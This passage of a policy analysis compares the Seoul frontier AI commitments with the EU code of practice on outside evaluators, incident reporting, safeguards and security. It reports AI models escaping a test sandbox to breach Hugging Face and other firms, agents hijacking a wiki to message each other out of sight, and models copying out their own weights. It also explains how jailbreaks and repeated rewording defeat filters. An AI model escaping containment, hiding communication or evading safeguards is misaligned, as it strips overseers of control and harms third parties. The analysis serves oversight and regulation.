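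The company may not store or analyse the inputs or outputs of outside evaluators' tests without the evaluators' express permission, so it can't study the questions and prepare the model for them. It can still run background checks on evaluators who might gain access to unreleased weights.

Together, these time allowances could require a company to start eight weeks before a release. The invented company plans to release its model on Tuesday 14 September 2027. If its evaluators need 20 business days and finish the day before, they must start by 17 August. If the company first holds a public call for 20 business days, it must open the call by 20 July. This schedule leaves no time for reading applications, signing contracts or fixing whatever the evaluators find. Both periods are only examples in the code, and a company could argue that less time is adequate for a simple test. But a company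 that releases a new model every few weeks would have to run several of these processes at once, keep evaluators on standing contracts or rely on the exception for similarly safe models.

### Access after release

Measure 3.5 adds a separate kind of outside testing once the model is on the market. A signatory must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the version on the market that is most capable with regard to the risk, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safety mitigations. Access must include both versions' chains of thought, if available. The signatory can provide access through an API (an interface that lets other software send requests to the model), on its premises, on hardware it supplies or by publishing the weights. Similarly safe or safer models are again exempt.

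Before release, a company appoints evaluators to examine particular risks. After release, evaluators apply for access, and the company must publish the criteria it uses to select them. The criteria may be stricter for access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. Accepting applications should bring in people with ideas for tests that the company didn't think to commission, but the company decides how many evaluators are "adequate".

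The rule on evaluators' results is looser after release. The company may look at the results, but only to assess and mitigate systemic risk. It may not train its models on the tests without the evaluators' express permission.

The code also protects these evaluators from retaliation. A company may not take legal or technical action against them, such as suing them or closing their accounts, because they tested the model or published what they found. To keep this protection, an evaluator must not intentionally:

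- disrupt the model's availability without permission;
- access, change or use confidential user data in breach of EU law;
- use the access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety and security.

The evaluator also must not use the findings to threaten anyone, and must follow the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

Under that procedure, the company can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is "exceptionally necessary", for instance because publication would materially increase the risk. If a researcher reported a flaw on Monday 4 October 2027, the company could normally hold back publication until 15 November.

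The limit on delays and the ban on retaliation appear only in Measure 3.5, not in Appendix 3.5, so an evaluator who tests a model before release has to rely on its contract. For example, when METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it received the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought, which is close to the access the code describes (METR, 2026). But METR disclosed in a note on independence that it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post.

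If OpenAI relied on an evaluation like this to meet Appendix 3.5, the company's approval of the post would be in tension with the rule that evaluators must reach their conclusions free from its control. OpenAI could reply that checking a post for secrets doesn't control the evaluators' conclusions. That is fair if the company only removes secrets, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it does.

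### How the duty changed during drafting

The first draft of the code would have had signatories ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", and it named the AI Office as a possible tester. The Decoder, which quoted the clause, pointed out that the AI Act did not provide for external audits of this kind. Some participants in the drafting objected to the AI Office's role. In the notes to the third draft, the drafters replied that the Office would not necessarily play any part before release and that companies could choose their own assessors.

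The code's third draft, which the European Commission published in March 2025, had a separate Commitment on independent external assessors. The final code splits the subject between Appendix 3.5 and Measure 3.5. Several details changed, but placing requirements in an appendix doesn't reduce their force, because Measure 3.2 requires signatories to test their models as Appendix 3 specifies.

| | Third draft | Final code |
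|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' task before release | Systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations | Model evaluations |
| Start of the duty | 2 November 2025 | No separate date |
| Example of a public search | At least two weeks | 20 business days |
| Benchmark scores of a "similarly safe" model | All lower than or equal to the reference model's | The same, but negligible differences and some minor increases are allowed |
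| Free access after release | For non-commercial research | For independent external evaluators, and includes chains of thought |
| Similarly safe models after release | Not exempt | Exempt |
| Normal limit on delaying publication | 30 days | 30 business days |

The biggest loss between the third draft and the final code is that outside assessors no longer have to look at the risk as a whole, which could have included criticising the company's scenarios or its estimate of the harm. They now only have to test the model. A model may pass every test because nobody tested for the right danger, and an assessor who only runs tests is less likely to notice this. The longer search and the access to chains of thought are gains.

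These changes followed a long dispute. Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, called mandatory outside assessment arguably the most contentious measure in the drafting. The law firm Slaughter and May reported that technology industry bodies considered the third draft's external risk assessments "burdensome". Other critics told the drafters that there were too few mature evaluators, so the third draft delayed the duty until November 2025.

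Soder and Oueslati argued that a company relying only on internal tests both sets the tests and judges the results. EU law already requires outside checks on syringes and boilers, and yearly outside scrutiny of very large online platforms. They added that small firms building products on these models have too little bargaining power to demand proof of safety, so they would benefit from independent testing. They said the cost would be minimal for the few companies that spend millions or billions on training. They recommended outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. The final code makes outside assessment the default and uses a four-week search as its example, but it also exempts similarly safe models.

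The comparison with boilers is of limited help because a boiler inspector can check the boiler against an agreed standard, while there is no agreed test for whether a model could help with a biological attack. An outside evaluator has to use its own judgment, just as the company does. Outside testing is still worthwhile because the outsider has less to gain from a reassuring answer, but its value depends heavily on how good and independent the evaluator is.

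### How the AI Office plans to judge evaluators

In 2026, the AI Office began working on how independent and qualified outside evaluators should be when companies engage them. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published in June, invited experts to discuss this question. It didn't cover the independent experts whom the Commission itself may appoint to evaluate a model under Article 92 of the AI Act.

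Experts from 19 organisations attended the online workshop on 15 July. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, an event report from October 2026, describes the aim as a system for scoring evaluators on qualification and independence. Participants suggested clarifying, among other things, how to score financial and management independence, the vaguest part of the code's definition. The AI Office says that evaluators should be free from a company's managerial, financial or operational "influence". This is arguably stricter than the code's test, which uses the word "dependence", because a contract worth 2% of an evaluator's income could influence it a little without making it dependent.

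The code contains no scoring system or minimum score, and the AI Office presents the report as its current views, which may change. But signatories recognise in the recitals that the chapter should be interpreted in accordance with AI Office guidance on the Act. If the Office turned its criteria into guidance, a company that had appointed a low-scoring evaluator would struggle to argue that the evaluator was "adequately qualified".

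However, stricter criteria reduce the number of qualified evaluators, so companies can more often truthfully report that they searched and found none. The AI Office should raise the standard only as fast as the supply of evaluators grows. It should also publish a list of the organisations that meet the standard, which would make it difficult for a company to say that it could not find one.

### Evaluators inside the company

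An embedded evaluator is an independent outsider with employee-like access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced such arrangements in autumn 2026.

Anthropic's came first, on 15 October, in a post that also mentions a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company embeds evaluators because it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it lets them see the information and share their reasoned conclusions. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and internal tools, with access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is slightly generous, because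 bank examiners answer to a public authority and banks must admit them.

METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

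Access doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a wider right than the one in its October terms, so the work may have run under a different agreement. To avoid helping other developers, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check the reasoning themselves.

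In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had argued that third-party assessments help "protect against blind spots". METR works inside both companies, which suggests the pool of trusted evaluators is still small.

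Neither text requires companies to embed evaluators, but the code does make some other forms of outside testing compulsory:

| Practice | Seoul commitments | The code |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | A general promise of external red-teaming | Required for each systemic risk, with two exceptions |
| Testing a version with few safeguards | Not mentioned | Required after release, and before release where appropriate |
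| Limit on delaying publication | Not mentioned | Required, but only for evaluators with access after release |
| Scoring evaluators | Not mentioned | Not required; the AI Office is developing criteria |
| Employee-like access | Not mentioned | Voluntary |
| Evaluators' right to comment on redactions | Not mentioned | Voluntary |

The AI Office may try to shape the voluntary practices. On 27 November the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited proposals for an online workshop on embedded evaluations in January 2027. Its questions include whether evaluators should see internal-only models, training data and incident records, on what grounds and for how long a company may delay publication, and whether individual evaluators should rotate or observe a cooling-off period. The invitation creates no new duty, but the code requires model evaluations to be at least state of the art.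 If embedded evaluation became the recognised way to test for some risks, a signatory might have to explain why it had not used it.

Embedded evaluators could also check whether a company follows its Framework. With a company laptop and access to internal systems, they can see whether staff skipped a test or ignored a warning, which an evaluator who has only the model can't. Paragraph VIII of the Seoul text covers outsiders who judge whether the Framework is adequate and whether the company follows it, as well as those who assess its models. The code's Appendix 3.5 requires outside testing only for models, and the code leaves outside checks on the Framework to the company's discretion.

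## What must a company report when something goes wrong?

The Seoul commitments don't require companies to report incidents to anyone. Commitment 9 of the EU code requires signatories to report serious incidents to the AI Office, with deadlines as short as two days. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, and lawyers still disagree about whether the companies had to report the break-ins.

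### The nearest Seoul promises

Two of the best practices in the Seoul preamble come close to addressing incident reporting. In one, the companies commit "to work toward information sharing", but the text doesn't specify what information, with whom or by when, so a company could claim to be doing this by occasionally meeting with its competitors.

Companies that signed the Seoul Commitments agree to "incentivize third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities", for instance by paying researchers who find flaws. These reports go to the company, and the Commitments do not require it to pass them on.

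Under paragraph VII, companies promise to tell the public how they are implementing the earlier paragraphs, so a company might have to disclose an incident that showed its model had crossed a threshold. But if criminals used a model below the threshold to black out a town, the company could choose not to disclose the model's role without breaking any specific promise.

The code's reporting duty was unusual when the Commission published the code. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

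### How a company keeps track of incidents

In the text published by Samwald and colleagues, Commitment 9 requires a signatory to have processes to track, document and report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle" and possible corrective measures. It must report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities.

Other people often hear about an accident before the model's developer does. If a pharmacy's chatbot, built on another company's model, recommends a dangerous dose, the pharmacy will probably find out first. Measure 9.1 therefore requires a signatory to review outside sources, such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. The signatory must also consider using its post-release monitoring methods to find incidents. It must tell users and the companies that build on its model about any direct channels for reporting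 incidents to itself or to the authorities.

Signatories recognise in a recital that they need to start collecting information before an incident, because they may otherwise lose or overwrite the evidence. For example, a company that deletes its logs after 30 days can't use them to explain an attack it learns about 40 days later.

In the same recital, signatories recognise that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this to the EU's rules on personal data breaches, under which a report doesn't automatically lead to sanctions. The law firm adds that it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice.

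### What a report contains

Measure 9.2 lists nine items of information, which a signatory reports to the best of its knowledge:

1. when the incident started and ended, at least approximately;
2. the harm, and who suffered it;
3. the chain of events that led to it;
4. the model involved;
5. the available material on the model's involvement;
6. what the company has done or intends to do in response;
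7. what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do;
8. an analysis of the root cause, including the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed or that someone got around;
9. any patterns from monitoring that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses.

The initial report covers the first seven items. If the company doesn't know something yet, it says so in the report rather than submitting the report late. The two items that require investigation can come later.

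The level of detail in a report depends on the severity of the incident, and the company may redact only what other EU laws require it to redact. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025. act legal remarked that one would expect the template to include a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

### The deadlines

The deadline for the initial report depends on the harm that the model's involvement directly or indirectly led to:

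- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights or a model's copying of its own weights to the outside;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

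These deadlines are in calendar days, whereas most of the code's other short deadlines are in business days. A company has twice as long to report a death as a network break-in, so the deadlines don't follow the severity of the harm. This is probably because an attack on a network may still be under way, and the authorities may be able to limit the damage.

The reporting deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, which may be long after the incident. They also apply if the company suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was a cause, so it can't wait for proof. It can miss them only "in exceptional circumstances", which the code doesn't define.

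While an incident remains unresolved, the company must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks after the initial one. The final report, with all nine items, is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. The company must keep its documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or of the incident, whichever is later.

### An invented incident

Suppose the invented company released its model in the EU on 14 September 2027, and criminals later use the model to break into a hospital's network and steal patient records. The company again waits until the last permitted day.

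| Date | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 November 2027 | Criminals break into the hospital's network | None yet, because the company doesn't know |
| 18 November 2027 | The hospital finds traces of the model and alerts the company | The five days start |
| 23 November 2027 | The company sends its initial report | Five days after learning of the model's involvement |
| 21 December 2027 | It sends an intermediate report | Four weeks after the initial report |
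| 18 January 2028 | It sends a second intermediate report | Four weeks after the first |
| 31 January 2028 | It has closed the criminals' accounts and repaired its filters, which resolves the incident | None |
| 31 March 2028 | It sends the final report | 60 days after resolution |
| 31 March 2033 | It may delete the final report | Five years after the date of the document |

The AI Office first hears from the company 15 days after the break-in, even though the company met a five-day deadline. If the hospital had never found the traces, the company might not have had to report anything.

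Now suppose that on 25 November the company learns that a patient died because the attack had locked doctors out of her file. The ten days for a death run from when the company became aware of its model's involvement "in the incident", which was 18 November. On a literal reading, the company has until 28 November to report the death, three days after learning of it. The code doesn't cover incidents that turn out to be worse than the initial report suggested. The safest course would be to tell the AI Office immediately instead of waiting for the December update.

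If the attack had also closed the emergency department, the two-day deadline might have applied. But the disruption must be "irreversible", and a closure that ends after a week is arguably reversible. That reading could also exclude most power cuts, which can hardly be the rule's purpose.

The code doesn't define when an incident is resolved, either. The company could have declared this one resolved on 23 November, after closing the criminals' accounts. The final report would then have been due on 22 January, and no intermediate reports would have been required. The company could also have kept the incident open for a year and put off the full root cause analysis, since intermediate reports need only contain further information "as available".

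### The incidents of summer 2026

The first major test of these rules was a breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems, and OpenAI revealed on 21 July that the agents responsible were its own. OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, with some safeguards turned off. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026) reported that they had compromised parts of the systems that run the platform.

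On 30 July, Anthropic announced that some of its Claude models had gained access to three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

Two earlier OpenAI incidents became public in September. In the spring, OpenAI agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another. In May, agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. The independent researchers who revealed the RubyGems incident said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had carried out harmless tasks and retrieved public information, and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' claim.

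The companies did not treat all four incidents in the same way:

| Incident | When it became public | What the Commission received |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | 16 July; OpenAI's part on 21 July | An incident report |
| Anthropic models at three companies | 30 July | Advance notice; no formal report confirmed |
| OpenAI agents on the German wiki | Late August to early September | An incident report, on an undisclosed date |
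| OpenAI agents at RubyGems | 11 September | No formal report as of 18 September |

The best evidence on timing comes from a Commission official. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo, Reuters, 31 July 2026) quotes the official as saying that both companies had informed the Commission "bilaterally" before the incidents became public. OpenAI must therefore have been in contact by 21 July, and Anthropic by 30 July. These contacts were not necessarily reports under Commitment 9. The official added that the companies would provide more information and that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally".

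Later accounts agree that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident under the AI Act. One of them, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (18 September), also quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

News reports disagree about whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 7 September that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI hadn't reported the wiki. Regnier's statement is the better evidence, because he spoke for the body that receives the reports and Reuters carried the same confirmation. Euractiv may have meant that OpenAI hadn't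 reported the incident on time.

The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that Regnier would not say when the report arrived. The date matters because, according to Reuters, OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks before the company said anything publicly. If they also waited weeks to tell the AI Office, they would have missed the code's five-day deadline, and probably the fifteen-day one, assuming either applied.

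### Is a break-in a serious incident?

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025), which quotes this definition, says that many of its terms are undefined or vague, and that industry has criticised the confusion this causes.

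Cybersecurity breaches aren't among the four harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident, but the code gives them their own five-day deadline, which would make little sense if a breach could never be a serious incident. However, under the code's glossary the Act's definitions prevail over competing interpretations, so a company could argue that the deadline covers only breaches that also cause one of the four harms, such as an attack that destroys a factory's machines.

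*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that the Act's definition of a serious incident "arguably" wouldn't cover the Hugging Face attack, because nobody died or was injured, and the attack disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental rights and caused no serious harm to property. The Commission has clarified in guidelines that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the paper notes that the guidelines aren't binding.

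Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in the Lawfare article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta cite this article in support of their own doubts. The two pieces are closer than they look, since both leave open the possibility of serious accidents that nobody has to report.

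The case for reporting a break-in is fairly strong for signatories of the code. They have accepted a deadline written for cyberattacks, and they recognise in a recital that the chapter should be interpreted in line with the AI Office's guidance on the Act, so they can't easily dismiss the Commission's reading as non-binding. A provider that hasn't signed could dismiss it more easily, because it has only the Act's vaguer wording to follow.

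### Do the rules cover models still in testing?

The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test, and the Act exempts some testing. Küsters, of the think tank CEP, argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident likely falls outside the reporting rules. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a company places a model on the market, and the duty to report in Article 55(1)(c) applies only to providers of models already on the market. Küsters concludes that companies have no clear channel for reporting such incidents to the AI Office. The lawyers cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also think the research exemption puts testing outside the rules.

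The first problem with this argument is factual. DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was already released and available in Europe, so its provider had a duty to report serious incidents. OpenAI has said that the unreleased model was chiefly responsible, but under Measure 9.3 even indirect involvement by Sol could trigger a report.

The Act's duties apply to the model, and filters around a model don't make it a different one. OpenAI would therefore have a weak case if it argued that the Sol in its laboratory, with safeguards turned off, was not the product it sold in Europe.

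The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks last from the start of a model's main training run until the company retires the model. Commitment 9 also covers a model's entire lifecycle. But the code is a way to demonstrate compliance with the Act and can't extend it. If Article 2(8) puts a test outside the Act, a signatory that hid an accident during that test would break its promise but perhaps not the law.

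Whether the research exemption applies also depends on what counts as testing. A model trying to hack a simulated company in a sealed environment is clearly being tested. If it breaks into a real company, the people affected are not part of any test, and it is harder to see why the exemption should cover what happens to them. As adopted in 2024, Article 2(8) doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions. The Act uses that phrase for planned trials, so it doesn't fit an accidental escape very well, but the limit suggests that lawmakers meant the exemption for work that stays in the laboratory.

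Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that legal experts have not agreed on how the AI Office can use its powers over a model that a company hasn't released. He described the Act as product legislation, built around concepts such as "placing on the market", which fit badly when an unreleased model interacts with real systems.

OpenAI probably did have to report the Hugging Face incident, mainly because one of the two models was on sale. It would be much harder to say whether a company had to report an accident involving only unreleased models. Such accidents may also be more dangerous, because companies test their most capable models before release, often with fewer safeguards. Küsters compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as in certified operations. He wants the Commission to use the code,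 guidance or a dedicated mechanism to clarify how companies should report incidents during testing. Guidance would be the quickest, but it could not override the exemption if a court agreed with his reading of Article 2(8).

### Harm outside the EU

Neither the Act's definition nor the code's deadlines expressly limit where the harm must occur, except in the category of fundamental rights, which refers to obligations under EU law. On its wording, Measure 9.3 would cover a death in Brazil as well as one in Belgium, if the Act covers the model.

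The AI Office has use for a report about an accident outside the EU, even though the Act defines systemic risk by its impact on the EU market. A model that attacks a hospital in São Paulo could attack one in Antwerp the next day, and the code is meant to assess and mitigate the model's risks wherever they first appear.

Fischer and Presta report that an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government, then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. If the breach counted as serious and the code applied to the model, OpenAI would have had five days to tell the AI Office, even though the victim was outside the EU.

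The Commission seems to consider location relevant. Its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, as summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), include how many incidents happened and where the EU was affected. But the Commission may only want to know where to look first, so the questions don't show that it thinks companies may leave out incidents elsewhere. It could settle the question with a sentence in its guidance.

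### Incidents that cause no clear harm

The wiki and RubyGems incidents raise a different problem, because no one has clearly established that either caused harm. The Next Web noted that when a model behaves in unintended ways but with no concrete consequence, there is "no obvious reporting clock". Euractiv wrote that OpenAI might be reading the duty to report fairly narrowly, since it had reported the Hugging Face incident, apparently the gravest of its known incidents, but not the RubyGems one. However, OpenAI did report the wiki incident, which suggests that it doesn't always wait for measurable damage.

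The code does not require an incident report for a near miss. But if a near miss materially undermines the company's reasons for accepting a model's risks, the company must update its Model Report, and the AI Office receives the new version. The company may also have to reassess its Framework. These steps follow only after the company decides that the near miss undermines its earlier judgment, and Commitment 9's deadlines do not apply to them.

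OpenAI could argue, for example, that the Hugging Face incident did not undermine its reasons for accepting GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber risks, because those reasons relied on filters it had turned off for the test. That might be true of the filters, but the argument would be less convincing about the model's propensities, because the company had learned that Sol could take part in an attack nobody had asked for.

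American law is narrower still. According to Arnold and Llerena, California, New York and Illinois share a definition of a "critical safety incident", and three of its four categories require actual harm. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena found it unclear whether the Hugging Face breach met all of these conditions. Fischer and Presta wrote in November that no known breakout had clearly met the state laws' standard.

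Arnold and Llerena would make reporting depend on how much an event would change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Events such as model theft and loss of control would then be reportable even if they harmed nobody. Because models often misbehave in small ways, this could flood regulators with trivial reports. To prevent that, they propose keeping reports for this wider category brief, reserving fuller disclosures for a narrower one, and allowing companies to combine reports.

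The code could adopt a modest version of this idea by requiring a short initial report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to a system outside the company, whatever the harm. This would cover Hugging Face and the three companies that Anthropic's models entered, but it might not cover RubyGems, where OpenAI disputes what its agents did. The rule would be much easier to apply than a test of whether harm to property was "serious".

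A wider definition wouldn't help if the company didn't notice the incident. Outside researchers found both the wiki takeover and the RubyGems incident. The code requires signatories to look for incidents, but its deadlines start only when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so they give it no reason to look harder.

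## What changed in the duties on safeguards, security and internal responsibility?

The duties meant to prevent safeguard failures are in paragraphs III, V and VI of the Seoul text and in Commitments 5, 6 and 8 of the code. Measure 1.3 of the code covers how a company revises its Framework. The code is stricter on almost all of these subjects. The biggest change is in security, where a short Seoul phrase about "robust security controls" became several pages of requirements. The duties on internal responsibility also became much more detailed, but some of those that look strictest are optional.

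### Safeguards that hold up against attack

Under paragraph III, in AGORA's copy, companies "articulate how risk mitigations will be identified and implemented" to keep risks within their thresholds, which is a promise to explain a method. A company whose method is to train its model to refuse dangerous requests would arguably keep paragraph III even if users could easily talk the model out of refusing. That failure would matter only if the company noticed that the failure had pushed the risk past a threshold.

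In Commitment 5 of the code, signatories promise to implement safety mitigations that ensure the model's systemic risks are acceptable. Measure 5.1 requires these mitigations to be appropriate, "including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". In the code, "including" introduces a minimum, so robustness is required. As examples of adversarial pressure, Samwald and colleagues give jailbreaking, where a user words a prompt to get around the safeguards, and fine-tuning attacks, where somebody retrains the model until it stops refusing.

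A good safeguard can perform much worse under adversarial pressure. Suppose a filter stops 95% of dangerous requests. Someone who rewords a request 14 times has about an even chance of getting a version past it (1 − 0.95^14 ≈ 51%), and after 50 attempts the chance is 92%. This assumes that the attempts are independent, and a company that closes accounts after a few blocked requests would do much better. But reporting only the 95% figure wouldn't show that the filter was robust.

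Signatories must also consider their release strategy when choosing safeguards. A filter that runs on the company's servers doesn't protect a model whose weights anyone can download, and whoever downloads them can fine-tune away the model's refusals. The code doesn't ban publishing weights, but Measure 5.1 makes it hard to justify for a model whose safety depends on filters or refusals.

Measure 5.1 lists eight kinds of safety mitigation as examples, and a signatory doesn't have to use any particular one. They include cleaning the training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, giving vetted users access first, and defending against a model that tries to subvert its other safeguards. The Seoul commitments' example, "modifying system behaviours", appears in the list as fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests.

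The code is also more demanding about testing safeguards. The Seoul companies said their risk assessments should consider how well mitigations work, and paragraph V says they should have processes to monitor this. Under Appendix 3.3 of the code, the amount of testing depends on how heavily the company relies on a safeguard. A chemistry filter needs little testing if the model isn't capable of helping to make a nerve agent even without it, but if the filter is the only thing that prevents such help, the company must attack it with at least state-of-the-art techniques and consider how likely it is to become less effective later.

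The code doesn't specify how robust is "sufficiently robust", so the company decides and defends its choice in the Model Report.

### Which attackers a company must plan for

Filters and refusals do little once someone has stolen a model's weights. In the Seoul preamble, the companies commit to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" to protect unreleased weights. They don't specify how much they will invest or which attackers the safeguards should stop.

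Under Measure 6.1 of the code, a signatory must define a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers its security is meant to stop. The goal must include:

- Outside groups that aren't states. The glossary describes them as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on the operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company.
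- Insiders, such as disgruntled employees, senior managers and industrial spies who have got themselves hired. AI models count as insiders too, so the goal has to cover a model that copies its own weights to the outside. The definition also includes accidental leaks.
- Any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do now and what it expects them to do later.

A budget of EUR 1 million is fairly modest for ten professionals working for six months. It comes to less than EUR 17,000 per person per month, which must also cover equipment and any bribes. The minimum therefore corresponds to a capable criminal group, which has far less money than a large state's intelligence service.

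The code's duty to include other expected attackers probably covers states for the most capable models, although the code doesn't name them. A company whose model would be valuable to a hostile government could hardly claim that it didn't expect that government to try to steal the model. Defending against states could be very expensive, and Anthropic cited the difficulty of doing so when it loosened its own policy.

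### The security measures in Appendix 4

Measure 6.2 requires a signatory to implement appropriate security mitigations to meet its goal, including those in Appendix 4. The appendix has five parts:

| Part of Appendix 4 | Examples of what a signatory does |
|---|---|
| General security | Uses multi-factor authentication, filters emails for phishing, installs software updates |
| Protecting unreleased weights | Registers every device that holds a copy; encrypts the weights with at least 256-bit security |
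| Limiting access through software | Authorises each person and program that needs access, and checks the list at least every six months |
| Insider threats | Runs background checks, isolates models in sandboxes, checks training data for tampering |
| Checking that the security works | Has testers attack its systems, pays outsiders who find flaws, keeps a team on call for alerts |

Each entry in the appendix pairs an objective with a measure for achieving it. A company may replace the measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the replacement in the Model Report. This is sensible because a list of specific technologies would soon be out of date.

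The company may phase in its protections as a model becomes more capable, so a model early in training can have lighter security than a finished one. A retired model that remains on a server still needs protection.

Appendix 4 is less demanding about outside checks. It calls for regular independent security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the company judges its own expertise. OpenAI's April 2025 policy was stricter as written. According to the Future of Life Institute, it called for regular third-party security audits for models at OpenAI's "High" capability level.

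Commitment 6 covers only the systemic risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. The sandboxes in Appendix 4 are meant to stop a model from copying its weights to the outside. If a model leaves its sandbox to attack someone else, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face, that falls mainly under the company's safety mitigations and its assessment of loss of control.

### The exemption for weaker models

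A model is exempt from all of Commitment 6 if its capabilities are "inferior to" those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This is probably because a thief would gain little by stealing a model when a better one is free. Companies therefore do not have to guard old models indefinitely, and the exemption covers more models each time someone publishes the weights of a more capable one.

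The code doesn't specify how to compare models with different strengths. Suppose the invented company has an older model that answers 52% of the laboratory questions correctly and can shut down 12 of the 20 simulated utilities. A free model answers 60% of the questions correctly but can shut down only 8 utilities. The free model might have the higher average score on general benchmarks, but a criminal who wanted to attack a power grid would still have reason to steal the older one. Given its purpose, the exemption should apply only if the free model is better at everything relevant to systemic risk.

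The exemption is harder to defend for sabotage. Someone who secretly changes a model that a bank or hospital uses can do damage whether or not a better model is free to download. But the exemption covers the whole Commitment, so it also removes the duty to check training data for tampering.

The exemption also has no express basis in the AI Act. Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for every model with systemic risk and does not mention models that anyone can download. A company that uses the exemption is therefore relying on the code's position that such a model can be adequately secured without special protection. This is a good defence because the Commission has assessed the code as adequate, but it is not conclusive.

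The exemption probably excludes few models that the Seoul commitments cover. Those commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and a model clearly worse than a free one is unlikely to qualify.

### Four responsibilities inside the company

In paragraph VI of the Seoul text, companies promise to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources". A company could keep this promise by giving all the responsibilities to one person.

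Measure 8.1 of the code names four responsibilities, which a signatory must define clearly and allocate across the levels of its organisation, "as suitable" for its structure. The levels run from the board that supervises the executives down to the operational teams, and include auditors if the company has them. The Measure also describes an arrangement that counts as compliance:

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it in the code's model arrangement |
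|---|---|---|
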